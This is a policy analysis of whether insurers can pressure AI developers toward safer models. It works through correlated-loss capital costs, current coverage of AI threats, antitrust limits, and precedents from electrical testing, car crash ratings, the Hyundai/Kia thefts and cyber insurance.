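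### When one fault hits every customer

Concentration gives insurers a strong reason of their own to care about the model. If most of their customers use the same model, a single fault could cause claims from all of them at once. Insurance depends on claims not arriving together, because an insurer pays the few customers who have losses from the premiums of everyone else.

The insurer with 1,000 customers in the earlier example expected to pay $10 million a year whether the losses were independent or came from one shared fault. But it also needs capital, which is money held in reserve for a bad year. Suppose it must hold enough to survive a year so bad that it happens only once in 200 years. That year would cost about $19 million if the losses are independent, and $1 billion if a single fault hits every customer.

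Investors who provide that capital expect a return. In the table, the minimum cost of insuring one customer is the average loss plus an assumed 10% annual return on the capital the insurer needs beyond that loss.

| Situation | Average loss per year | Loss in a 1-in-200 year | Minimum cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| One shared model, 1% chance of a fault | $10 million | $1 billion | $109,000 |
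| Four models with 250 customers each | $10 million | $250 million | $34,000 |
| One shared model, chance of a fault cut to 0.6% | $6 million | $1 billion | $105,400 |
| One shared model, insurer pays at most $50,000 per customer | $0.5 million | $50 million | $5,450 |

The shared model makes the insurance about ten times as expensive, although the average loss hasn't changed. Few customers would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

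The fourth row weakens the hope that insurers will press developers for safer models. The developer has made the fault 40% less likely, but the insurer's cost falls by only about 3%, because the insurer still has to hold enough capital to pay everybody if the fault occurs. If the chance fell below 0.5%, the fault would no longer count under the 1-in-200 rule, but a sensible insurer wouldn't ignore it. Capping the payment cuts the cost by 95%, and the insurer can do that by itself by adding a sentence to the policy.

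The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. A large insurer also covers houses and cars, and it can use some of the same capital for all of them because an AI fault and a hurricane are unlikely to happen at the same time. A real fault would also probably not cost every customer the same amount. But the ranking of the options would probably not change, because spreading customers across models and capping payments both reduce the size of the worst case, while a safer model mainly makes it happen less often.

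### What insurers cover now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how insurers treat AI losses. It compares each of 55 kinds of AI threat, such as hallucinations, copyright infringement and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions on the market in May 2026.

Three people coded each combination independently, with language models helping to find and check sources. They marked whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, was unclear about it or had no public position on it. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

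| What insurers say in public | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found | 969 | – |

So where insurers take any position, they claim to cover the threat slightly more than half the time. The true share is probably lower. Leung and colleagues worked from public material and counted hallucinations as covered if an insurer's website mentioned them, whatever the policy itself might say. They acknowledge that their figure for cover is an upper limit. They also counted ISO's generative AI exclusions as applying to only three of the 55 threats, though on a broad reading the exclusions could apply to many more.

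The counts don't measure how much harm is covered either. Some of the 55 threats overlap, and each counts once whether it is common or rare. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper cited by Leung and colleagues, compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the paper found no incidents of it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most common threat in recent incidents.

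The most important threat for frontier developers is what Leung and colleagues call foundation model concentration, in which a failure at one developer causes losses for many insured companies. They found no public product that covers such losses across all of an insurer's customers, and they consider this the only really new insurance problem on their list. Insurers have dealt with correlated losses from events such as hurricanes, but a hurricane has a recorded path and a measured wind speed, while a bad model update may have no clear starting time or agreed measure of severity.

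### Cap the loss or fix the model?

Leung and colleagues examine six ways to handle this risk and put them in the order in which they expect them to appear:

1. Developers promise to cover some claims, as they already do for copyright.
2. Customers spread their work across several developers.
3. Groups of similar companies set up their own insurers.
4. Reinsurers create a shared pool.
5. Investors buy bonds that lose value if a developer has a serious failure.
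6. A government pays for losses beyond what private insurers can bear.

Nothing on the list requires a developer to make its model safer. Copyright indemnities and customers' ability to leave might encourage it to, but the other four items mainly affect who pays for losses. Leung and colleagues expect that, for the next year or two, insurers will set low limits for losses from a shared failure or exclude failures at a developer entirely. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to improve AI safety, have already recommended that insurers exclude such failures for now.

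This looks like the most likely response to me too — the table above gives insurers little reason to do anything harder.

 A cap costs the insurer nothing to write and needs nobody else's consent.

The risk of correlated loss could still lead to some demands on developers. An insurer that wants to limit its exposure to one model has to know which customers use it, so it has a reason to ask for the exact model and version. It may also want prompt notice of faults, so that customers can switch to a backup before losses mount. Meeting both requests would take a developer much less work than retraining a model.

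Spreading customers across developers can both strengthen and weaken the pressure on them. A vendor with a second model ready can drop the first more easily, which gives it more bargaining power. But, as noted earlier, an insurer that wants this spread may stop recommending the safest model once too many of its customers use it.

### How much power do insurers have?

Insurers need alternatives of their own to win a dispute with a customer. Leung and colleagues counted eight products that claim to cover hallucinations. If one insurer turned a vendor away because of the model it used, the vendor could try several others. The products differ in structure and price, but an insurer that made unusual demands would probably lose customers before any developer heard about the demands.

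Fewer companies back these products than the number of products suggests. Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Vouch are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while insurers bear the losses. Many of those insurers belong to the Lloyd's market. Many insurers also depend on reinsurers, whose conditions could affect the customers of several competing sellers.

Reinsurers also see the shared risk most clearly. Suppose ten insurers could each lose $1 billion from a fault in the same model. Each keeps the first $50 million of its loss and reinsures the rest with the same company. Every insurer can survive the fault, but the reinsurer would owe $9.5 billion, so it has more reason than any of them to find out how the developer tests its updates.

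A reinsurer may still find it easier to limit its own exposure than to press developers for changes. Leung and colleagues suggest that reinsurers either set explicit limits on losses from a model failure or exclude those losses and sell separate cover for them. They also suggest a study of the whole market, like the one that preceded Lloyd's rules on silent cyber. Those rules required insurers to state clearly whether property policies covered cyber losses. A similar rule for AI would make policies clearer without requiring anything of developers.

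Insurers could gain power by acting together, but American antitrust law limits this. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. The exemption doesn't protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation, and Congress removed it for most health insurance in 2021.

The Supreme Court explained what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states had accused insurers and reinsurers of working together to narrow the standard general liability forms drafted by ISO, the same organisation that wrote the AI exclusions. The Court held that insurers commit a boycott if they refuse unrelated business in order to force policy terms on somebody, but not if they merely agree on the terms of a particular policy.

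Under this distinction, if five insurers agreed to exclude losses caused by any model without an outside audit, the exemption might protect them because they would be agreeing on the terms of the AI policy itself. If they also refused to sell fire insurance to companies that used such a model, that would look much more like a boycott. A court might decide that even the first agreement is not exempt, because its real target would be a developer that wasn't buying the policy. State antitrust laws could also apply, and few insurers would want to be the first to test these questions in court.

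A single reinsurer can avoid most of this difficulty by setting its own conditions without consulting competitors. Each insurer can also decide independently to use a published standard. Either approach would be slower than a joint refusal, and would depend on each company deciding that better information about a model is worth more to it than another exclusion.

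## Have insurers of users changed what manufacturers make?

Insurers of drivers and buildings have influenced the companies that make cars and electrical goods, even though those companies don't buy the insurance. American insurers began paying for tests of electrical goods in the 1890s and for published crash ratings in 1995. In 2023 some refused to cover Hyundais and Kias that were too easy to steal. In each case the insured was a user, like the bank, and the manufacturer was in roughly the position of a frontier developer.

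### Underwriters Laboratories and electrical goods

Early electrical wiring started many fires, and fire insurers paid for the damage. Insurers could have a building's wiring inspected, but an inspector couldn't easily tell whether a switch would overheat after a year of use. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago for insurers. The next year, he used money from fire insurers' associations to set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

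The laboratory tested fittings and listed the ones that passed. Insurers and inspectors used the lists to judge whether a building was safe enough. A builder who wanted affordable fire insurance had a reason to buy listed goods, and wholesalers had a reason to stock them. A manufacturer whose switch wasn't on the list could lose sales, so it sent the switch to the laboratory and changed the design if the switch failed. From 1906 the laboratory also sent inspectors to factories, because later switches might not be as good as the sample it had tested.

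The builder could meet the insurer's condition by choosing a different switch. Changing models is harder for the bank in the earlier examples, because it has to test its agent again.

Trout counts this among insurers' successes, and his account of fire insurance helps explain why they would pay for it. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the street gains from that protection. Similarly, no builder would pay to test every switch on sale, but insurers that together covered most of a city's buildings could expect to get their money back.

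It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because wiring methods, building materials and fire brigades were improving too. The law also gave manufacturers a reason to seek the laboratory's label. Insurers helped to write the first National Electrical Code in 1897, cities and states then made versions of it binding, and local inspectors came to rely on the label. Federal workplace rules later required a recognised laboratory's approval for much electrical equipment. Manufacturers that seek the label today may do so more to satisfy inspectors than insurers. The case is good evidence that insurers can create a test that manufacturers care about, but weaker evidence that insurance alone can sustain that interest.

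### Crash ratings and the small overlap test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Drivers can choose a well-rated car even if no insurer requires it. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, manufacturers design cars with the tests in mind because they know buyers consult the ratings. Actuarial Review's *Insurers let go of brakes on troubled vehicle models* adds that carmakers often boast about IIHS's top awards.

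By 2012 almost every car earned a good rating in the Institute's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars, only the front corner of the car had hit something, such as a tree or another vehicle. The Institute therefore added the small overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier often misses the main frame rail, so other parts of the car have to absorb most of the energy.

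IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that only about 10% of cars earned a good rating when the programme began, and 40% were rated poor. By 2023, virtually every car the Institute tested was rated good.

*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that thirteen carmakers had already redesigned models to do better in the test. Some reinforced the compartment around the driver or added fender structures that absorb energy. Others added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, away from it.

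Government rules don't explain this well, because federal safety standards had no small overlap test. Fear of lawsuits or improvements in engineering might have led carmakers to strengthen their cars anyway, but they are unlikely to explain why thirteen carmakers prepared for the same kind of crash in the same two years.

Better evidence comes from crash tests on the passenger's side. The first version of the test hit only the driver's side. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened only the side that the Institute tested. This strongly suggests that the ratings caused the redesigns, since a general effort to make cars safer would have helped both sides. The Institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and by 2023 nearly every car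 did well there too.

An AI developer could respond to a published test in the same way, by fixing the behaviour that the test measures and little else. Gallagher Re has a similar worry, that developers will build models to suit benchmarks. When manufacturers did this, the Institute added tests, which it could do because it had steady funding and nobody needed to renegotiate a contract.

The ratings also predicted deaths on real roads. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjustments for the driver, the type of car and its weight. The reduction was 11% for the next-best rating, "acceptable". For "marginal" it was 5%, which *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* does not treat as statistically significant.

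The 12% reduction is for all frontal crashes, because the Institute couldn't identify small overlap crashes in federal data, so it may understate the redesigns' effect on small overlap crashes. If a quarter of the deaths happened in small overlap crashes and the redesigns helped only in those, deaths in them would have to fall by 48% to bring the total down by 12%. But cars with good ratings may also have had other safety improvements that the adjustments missed, in which case the redesigns account for less of the reduction.

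IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, by calculating how many more people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had never risen. This method credits the ratings with every such improvement, including any that carmakers would have made without them. The federal government also had crash standards and its own star ratings in those years. It adopted roof strength requirements similar to the Institute's, and the Institute later dropped its roof test. The true number is therefore probably lower. But insurers gave the Institute only $600 million over the period, or about $23 million a year, so the programme would have been an excellent investment even if it had saved far fewer lives.

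Trout notes that insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. When the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm and other insurers challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't justified it.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Of these cases, the Hyundai and Kia thefts are the closest to the threat considered earlier, in which an insurer refuses to cover a customer because of a product the customer uses. Electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key, were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models sold in the United States in the 2015 model year, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Thieves worked out how to use a screwdriver and a USB cable to start Hyundais and Kias that had no immobiliser, and videos of the method spread on social media.

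| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | The videos spread and thefts start to rise |
| September 2022 | Insurers' claims data show that some models are about twice as likely as other cars to be stolen |
| January 2023 | Newspapers report that State Farm and Progressive are refusing new policies; Kia starts updating cars |
| February 2023 | Both manufacturers begin a wider release of free anti-theft software |
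| March 2023 | Minnesota announces an investigation |
| October 2024 | A court approves a $145 million settlement with owners |
| December 2025 | Hyundai and Kia settle with 35 attorneys general |
| May 2026 | A jury hears an insurer's test case against Hyundai |
| September 2026 | An appeals court revives insurers' claims against the Korean parent companies |

The claims data came from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that collects claims records from many insurers. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Major insurance companies halt new policies for Kias, Hyundais* (2023) called the refusals seemingly unprecedented. State Farm described its refusals as temporary and limited to some states and models. Progressive raised prices and restricted new policies in some areas, but kept its existing customers. It said that in some markets thieves were almost 20 times more likely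 to steal these cars than other cars.

The refusals by two large insurers probably didn't cause the manufacturers to start work on the software update. *2 major auto insurers are refusing to cover certain Hyundai, Kia models* (Valdes-Dapena, 2023) reported within days of the first newspaper stories that both manufacturers were already developing it, and that immobilisers were already standard on all their new cars. Kia had begun telling owners about the update. However, insurers may have tightened their rules before the newspapers noticed, and the refusals may have sped up the release.

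The refusals were also poorly suited to influencing the manufacturers, because they applied to older cars that Hyundai and Kia had already sold. An owner in St. Louis who couldn't find cover might never buy another Kia, but the company kept the money from the first one. AI developers are more exposed because they charge for each use of a model, so a developer loses income as soon as an insurer's refusal makes a vendor switch to a competitor's model.

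State regulators also limited refusals. In February 2023, the Connecticut Insurance Department reminded insurers that they had to file any change in rates or underwriting rules with it first, and said that no insurer in the state had taken the steps needed to stop covering the cars.

### How well did the software work?

HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared insurance claims for cars with and without the update in 2023 and 2024. It adjusted for the car's model and age, the driver's age, the state and several other differences. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in before finding out the car wouldn't start.

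The comparison is weakened by the fact that owners chose whether to get the update, and those who did may also have been more careful about where they parked. Still, few AI insurers could produce a comparison this good, because HLDI had claims data from many insurers and the manufacturers told it exactly which cars had received the software and when.

But the update explains only part of the fall in thefts. By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais had it. If the software cut thefts of those cars by 46% and did nothing for the others, thefts of eligible Hyundais would have fallen by about 19%. But theft claims fell by 71% from their peak in mid-2023. HLDI suggests that thieves may have stopped targeting these models in general, perhaps because they had heard about the software. The craze may also simply have passed. Even after the fall, eligible Hyundais had nearly 11 theft claims a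 year for every 1,000 insured cars, compared with an average of below three for all manufacturers.

### Lawsuits, state officials and publicity

The software update was a fairly cheap fix, and state officials later secured a more expensive one. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) describes an agreement in which the two manufacturers will offer every affected owner a free metal protector for the ignition. They estimate this could cost more than $500 million. They had previously offered the protector only for the roughly 20% of cars that couldn't take the software update. The states alleged that thieves could often get around the update. Hyundai and Kia also promised to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States, which they said they were already doing.

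Owners' lawsuits had reached the federal courts by 2022, before the reported refusals, so they may have influenced the decision to develop the software. Insurers sued too. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss (subrogation). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that several hundred insurers sought more than $1 billion from the two manufacturers, about twice the estimated cost of the ignition protectors. The manufacturers argued that insurers had collected premiums for taking on exactly this risk, but the judge rejected that as a reason to dismiss the case.

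The lawsuits are still going on. Law360's *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation* describes State Automobile Mutual's case against Hyundai's American company as a test for other insurers. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that about 200 insurers can again pursue the Korean parent companies, although a lower court still has to settle one question about its jurisdiction.

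The appeals court pointed out that Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada. Canadian law has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007. In the United States, where the manufacturers could choose, they often left them out. American insurers covered the less secure cars for years without persuading Hyundai and Kia to match their Canadian models.

The refusals seem to have been the least important pressure on the manufacturers. Publicity about the thefts hurt the brands before insurers pulled back, and state officials obtained the most expensive repair. Insurers probably had more effect by sharing claims data, which gave everyone else reliable numbers, and perhaps by threatening a billion-dollar lawsuit.

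An AI insurer would find it harder to bring a similar lawsuit because developers cap their liability in their standard terms. Kia buyers don't normally agree to such a cap.

### Which conditions hold for AI models?

| | Electrical goods | Small overlap ratings | Hyundai and Kia | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could measure the fault? | A laboratory that insurers funded | IIHS, by crashing cars | HLDI, from shared claims data | Outside testers, for some kinds of behaviour |
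| Were losses frequent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small errors are frequent; catastrophes aren't |
| Were products comparable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models are, in part; finished agents much less so |
| Did insurers act together? | Yes, on testing | Yes, on testing | On data and in court; the refusals appear to have been separate | Very little so far |
| How concentrated were the makers? | Many makers of small fittings | About a dozen large carmakers | Two related companies had most of the problem | Three developers have most of the sales |

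Measurement is the most encouraging part of the comparison. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan can already show large differences between models, and AI tests are much cheaper than crash tests. At Gallagher Re's figure of $5,000 for one broad set of tests, a thousand runs would cost $5 million, less than a quarter of what car insurers give IIHS in a year. But AI insurers have no counterpart to HLDI. Without many claims to compare, they can't show that a model with a better score costs them less.

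Ratings of AI models would also go out of date faster than ratings of cars. One poor rating for the Chevrolet Blazer applied to every model year from 1995 to 2004. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a laboratory that took a year to test a model would be rating one that few customers still used. It would have to test each model within days of its release, or get access before then.

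Frequent losses matter for a similar reason. IIHS could check its small overlap ratings against eight years of fatal crashes. Insurers could probably check ratings of AI models against wrong refunds or bad mortgage advice once enough customers had cover. They couldn't do the same for AI systems that help somebody attack a power grid, because even one such attack would be too many, and insurers could learn little from it about which model was safest.

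The buyers in these cases also had a reason to care because the harm could fall on them. A fire burns the owner's building, a weak car injures its driver, and a thief takes the owner's Kia. The car thefts harmed other people too. In Minneapolis alone, officials linked them to five homicides and 265 road accidents in 2022. This wider harm is a large part of the attorney general's case against the manufacturers, but the theft insurers were suing to recover what they had paid to car owners. Similarly, a bank would care more about a model that misleads the bank's customers than about one that helps criminals elsewhere.

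Trout argues that insurance has much more potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders than from small risks and product accidents, because buyers already punish companies for the latter. If he is right, these cases understate what insurers could achieve with the largest AI risks. But they don't show how insurers would do it, and Trout thinks it would require government intervention.

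For everyday faults, the IIHS crash ratings are the best example to copy. A published rating would reach the many deployers that have no AI cover, and no insurer would have to turn away a customer. It would also avoid much of the legal risk of a joint refusal, as long as each insurer decided for itself how to use the results. AIUC-1 certifies a vendor's agent only if the vendor applies, whereas IIHS rates cars without waiting for carmakers to volunteer.

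### What does carmaking show about concentration?

Carmaking was far less concentrated in 2012 than AI is now. The seven largest carmakers sold roughly 85% of new cars in the United States, and each had less than a fifth of the market. On the concentration measure used in the previous section, the industry scored around 1,150, compared with more than 3,400 for the three big AI developers.

The American car market of the mid-1960s is a closer match. General Motors sold about half of all new cars, Ford about a quarter and Chrysler about 15%, for a score of around 3,350. Crash protection was poor, and much of the early improvement followed a federal safety law that Congress passed in 1966. Buyers in the 1960s had no crash ratings to compare, so this case doesn't prove that ratings fail when there are only three large sellers. But it does mean we can't assume that the success of the small overlap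 test, in a market with at least thirteen carmakers, would be repeated in AI.

A rating puts pressure on a manufacturer when a competitor already has a better one. In 2012, about 10% of the cars that IIHS tested were rated good, so buyers could choose a safer car. Suppose each company has an independent 10% chance of doing well in a new test before making any changes. The chance that at least one does well is 75% with thirteen companies but only 27% with three. If all three do badly, none loses customers to a safer rival.

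That risk is smaller for behaviours on which models already differ. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so buyers who care about guessing can choose Argon. Insurers could start with tests of such behaviours, because a developer with a poor score has a competitor to catch up with.

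## Did cyber insurers change software companies?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and some computer failures. It is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because the businesses that buy it depend on a few software and cloud companies. A bank can insure against attacks that exploit a flaw in Windows, but only Microsoft can fix it. Insurers have sold this cover for about twenty years, so if they had much influence on software companies, there should be signs of it by now.

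### The case that cyber insurance did little

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance market back to a 2002 California law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Many of those people sued, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. It hoped insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked, then offer lower premiums to customers that adopted them.

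Schwarcz and Wolff think this hope mostly failed. Companies didn't have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet, so insurers had poor data. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers didn't foresee a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell well-protected customers from badly protected ones, because they relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. Most insurers therefore based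 premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as one that didn't.

The lawyers that insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which precautions had been in place, because people suing the company could use the record. This made the insurers' data worse. And since one flaw could affect thousands of customers at once, many insurers excluded state-sponsored attacks and limited how much cyber cover they sold. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, and would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and test their systems.

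Trout replied in January 2026 that insurers have started to overcome the information problem by scanning customers' systems continuously and working with cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. Insurers also agree on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. Trout accepts the criticism of the lawyers and thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require more openness and clarify who is liable.

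The two sides also disagree about the ransomware surge. In his longer paper, Trout treats the insurers' heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the pandemic, and notes that claims later fell back to their earlier share of premiums. But Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge began in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

Trout's figures show that insurers can make money from cyber risk. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. But an insurer can achieve that by charging everybody enough, without making anybody safer. At-Bay, an insurer that scans its customers, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that they made claims 50% more often in 2025 than in 2021. Claims might have risen even faster without the scans, but the increase doesn't suggest that scanning has solved the problem.

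### Who had to do the work?

Multi-factor authentication is the best example of a precaution that insurers spread. Some major insurers won't quote a price unless a business uses it for all remote access, according to Arete's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Ransomware*. Riedenstein credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard.

But the customer has to switch the feature on and deal with staff who lose their phones. Software companies only have to offer it, and the large ones already did. Insurers' demands may have pushed some slower suppliers to add it.

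Suppliers could have done more by switching on multi-factor authentication for everyone. In 2024 intruders used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of about 165 customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication, but those accounts weren't using it. Insurers had been asking their own customers to use it for years, but Snowflake didn't make it the default until a few months after these well-publicised thefts, and then only for people using newly created accounts.

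Insurers do have a good reason to concentrate on customers. Seymour, who works for the cyber insurer Coalition, and Woods studied more than 90,000 American firms and found that software flaws made up only 15% of the security problems they observed. Insecure settings were a bigger problem. Customers can correct their own settings, often in an afternoon, but suppliers choose the default settings, so they could also prevent some of these problems.

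### Insurers that ranked products

Two insurers, At-Bay and Coalition, went further and compared customers' claims according to the products they used. AI insurers haven't published anything like this.

Tyra, in *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, used At-Bay's claims from mid-2018 to May 2022, covering about 40,000 policies. Among customers without a separate email security product, those with Google Workspace had 41% fewer email-related incidents than average. Those with Microsoft 365 had 18% more, and those running Microsoft's Exchange software on their own servers had 59% more. At-Bay then built the results into its prices, so what customers paid depended on their email supplier. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers don't set prices this way.

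At-Bay said a typical company could have saved up to 50% on its premium by choosing the best product. That looks optimistic. Email incidents made up 41% of At-Bay's claims in the first half of 2022, so even a product that stopped all of them would have prevented less than half of a typical customer's claims. Trinity Cyber's *How cyber insurers are redefining risk* suggests a saving of 5–12% for replacing a risky remote-access device, or $2,000 to $4,800 a year on a $40,000 premium. As a security company, Trinity Cyber has no obvious reason to understate the saving.

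Remote access products differ even more. Many companies let staff reach the office network from elsewhere through a virtual private network (VPN), and attackers look for flaws in the device that runs it. TechTarget's *Coalition* (2024) reports Coalition's findings on these devices. At-Bay published its own findings in *New Annual InsurSec Report Provides Detailed Anatomy of Ransomware Attacks* (2024) and *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*.

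| Product | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ASA devices exposed to the internet | Nearly 5 times as likely to lead to a claim in 2023 | TechTarget |
| Fortinet devices exposed to the internet | Twice as likely to lead to a claim, 2021–2023 | TechTarget |
| Cisco and Citrix VPNs that customers manage themselves | 11 times the risk of a direct ransomware attack in 2023, compared with a cloud-managed VPN or none | At-Bay |
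| Cisco and Citrix VPNs | 6.8 times the risk of ransomware in 2024, compared with no detectable VPN | At-Bay |
| SonicWall devices | The way in for 55% of ransomware attacks through remote access in 2025 | At-Bay |

The SonicWall figure is a share of attacks, so it doesn't show whether SonicWall's devices are riskier than others. If SonicWall had sold 55% of all such devices, we would expect the same share of attacks from an average product. The comparisons for Cisco and Citrix are better, but companies that run their own equipment may also be worse at maintaining it. Techzine's *Complex VPNs make companies more vulnerable* points to the difficulty of securing equipment on a company's own premises, whoever made it. TechTarget mentions a Cisco flaw that attackers were still exploiting years after Cisco released a fix in 2020.

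Past claims can also be a poor guide to which product attackers will choose next. Cisco and Citrix looked worst in At-Bay's 2024 data, but the next year a ransomware group called Akira targeted SonicWall devices. A company that had replaced its Cisco device with a SonicWall one because of the rankings would have been exposed to Akira's attacks. At-Bay gave its customers better advice, which was to replace such devices with cloud-based services.

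### How suppliers responded

Google clearly noticed the email ranking, because it put At-Bay's report on its Workspace website. That is the fourth of the five links between an insurer and a developer described earlier. There is no good evidence of the fifth, in which the supplier changes its product. In At-Bay's 2025 rankings, Google was still the best of the main email providers, at 29% below average, and Microsoft 365 was still 13% above. Google's lead over Microsoft had shrunk since 2022 because Google's own results got worse. Claims from its customers had tripled in a year, while claims from Microsoft's had risen 65%.

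Coalition's *Why We Built the Risky Tech Ranking* introduces a quarterly list of 100 suppliers, partly intended to put direct pressure on them to make their products more secure. A supplier's score is the number of known flaws in its products multiplied by the flaws' average risk. A supplier with 200 flaws and an average risk of 0.05 scores 10, twice as much as a supplier with ten flaws and an average risk of 0.5, but the first may simply sell more products or report its flaws more openly. A large supplier could therefore reasonably dismiss its score, and suppliers could lower their scores by publishing fewer flaws.

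In early 2026, Coalition complained in *The Patchwork Dilemma* that it had just notified customers about login flaws in Fortinet products for the third time in under two months. It was the 14th time in less than four years that Coalition had asked customers to repair a critical Fortinet flaw. Coalition argued that suppliers had no incentive to fix the underlying problems because the market was rewarding their failures with "rising stock prices and increased sales". Since 2021, Coalition had been finding that customers with exposed Fortinet devices had twice the usual risk of a claim, but by its own account those findings had achieved little.

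Fortinet has begun removing SSL VPN, a common type of VPN, from its firewalls, a change that insurers would welcome. Coalition's *Fortinet SSL VPN Decision Presents New Risks* explains that this type needs a login page that anyone on the internet can reach, which attracts attackers. But Fortinet had plenty of other reasons to act, including the attacks themselves and repeated government warnings about its products.

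SonicWall publicly places more of the responsibility on customers. SonicWall (2026) says most small and medium-sized businesses are losing ground because of seven "predictable, preventable gaps", not sophisticated attacks.

Insurers' own requests went to customers too. Coalition's *Attackers Actively Targeting Critical Vulnerability in SonicWall SSL VPN* told users to switch the VPN off if they could, and CFC's *Client advisory* (2025) told them to install SonicWall's fix. Araullo's *One ransomware crew now drives half of all cyber claims* presents At-Bay's findings as a lesson for insurers in choosing customers. (The headline overstates the findings, because Akira was behind just over 40% of ransomware claims, not half of all claims.) SonicWall would lose sales if many insurers turned away its users, but insurers rarely seem to be that strict. Carrier Management (2025) reports that more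 than 65% of businesses applying to Coalition had at least one login page exposed to the internet.

At-Bay and Coalition also sell security services. At-Bay advertises that none of the customers using its round-the-clock monitoring made an Akira claim in 2025. The monitoring may well work, but At-Bay earns a fee when a customer buys it and no fee when SonicWall improves its firewall.

### Cyber Catalyst

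Insurers have also worked together to rate security products. The insurance broker Marsh launched a programme called Cyber Catalyst with eight insurers, including Allianz, Beazley and Munich Re (Marsh 2019). Each insurer scored the products separately, then Marsh combined the scores and published the names of the products that did well.

Suppliers submitted more than 150 products in the first year, and 17 earned the designation, according to Marsh's *2020 Cyber Catalyst Program Opens With Leading Cyber Insurers* (2020). So suppliers will answer insurers' questions if approval might help them sell. It isn't clear that any supplier improved its product to qualify, since a good product could have earned the designation unchanged.

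The reward for customers was also vague. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, companies that used the chosen products might get better terms but would have to negotiate them with each insurer. Forrester's *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* objected that nobody had said how much premiums would fall.

Cyber Catalyst was also aimed at products that defend against attacks, and suppliers had to apply. A company whose ordinary office software let attackers in could therefore ignore the programme, whereas carmakers could not opt out of insurers' crash tests. Microsoft, which makes much of that office software, was the programme's technical adviser.

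### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. No attacker was involved. The outage closely resembled what AI insurers fear from a bad model update, so it is a good test of whether insurers demand changes from a supplier after a large failure that hits many customers at once.

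CrowdStrike did change after its faulty update. Within five days it had promised more testing, gradual release of similar updates, and more control for customers over when they received them. That was too soon for insurers to have had much influence, since most had barely begun to count their claims. CrowdStrike's furious customers and falling share price gave it stronger reasons to hurry. Delta Air Lines later sued the company over losses of about $500 million.

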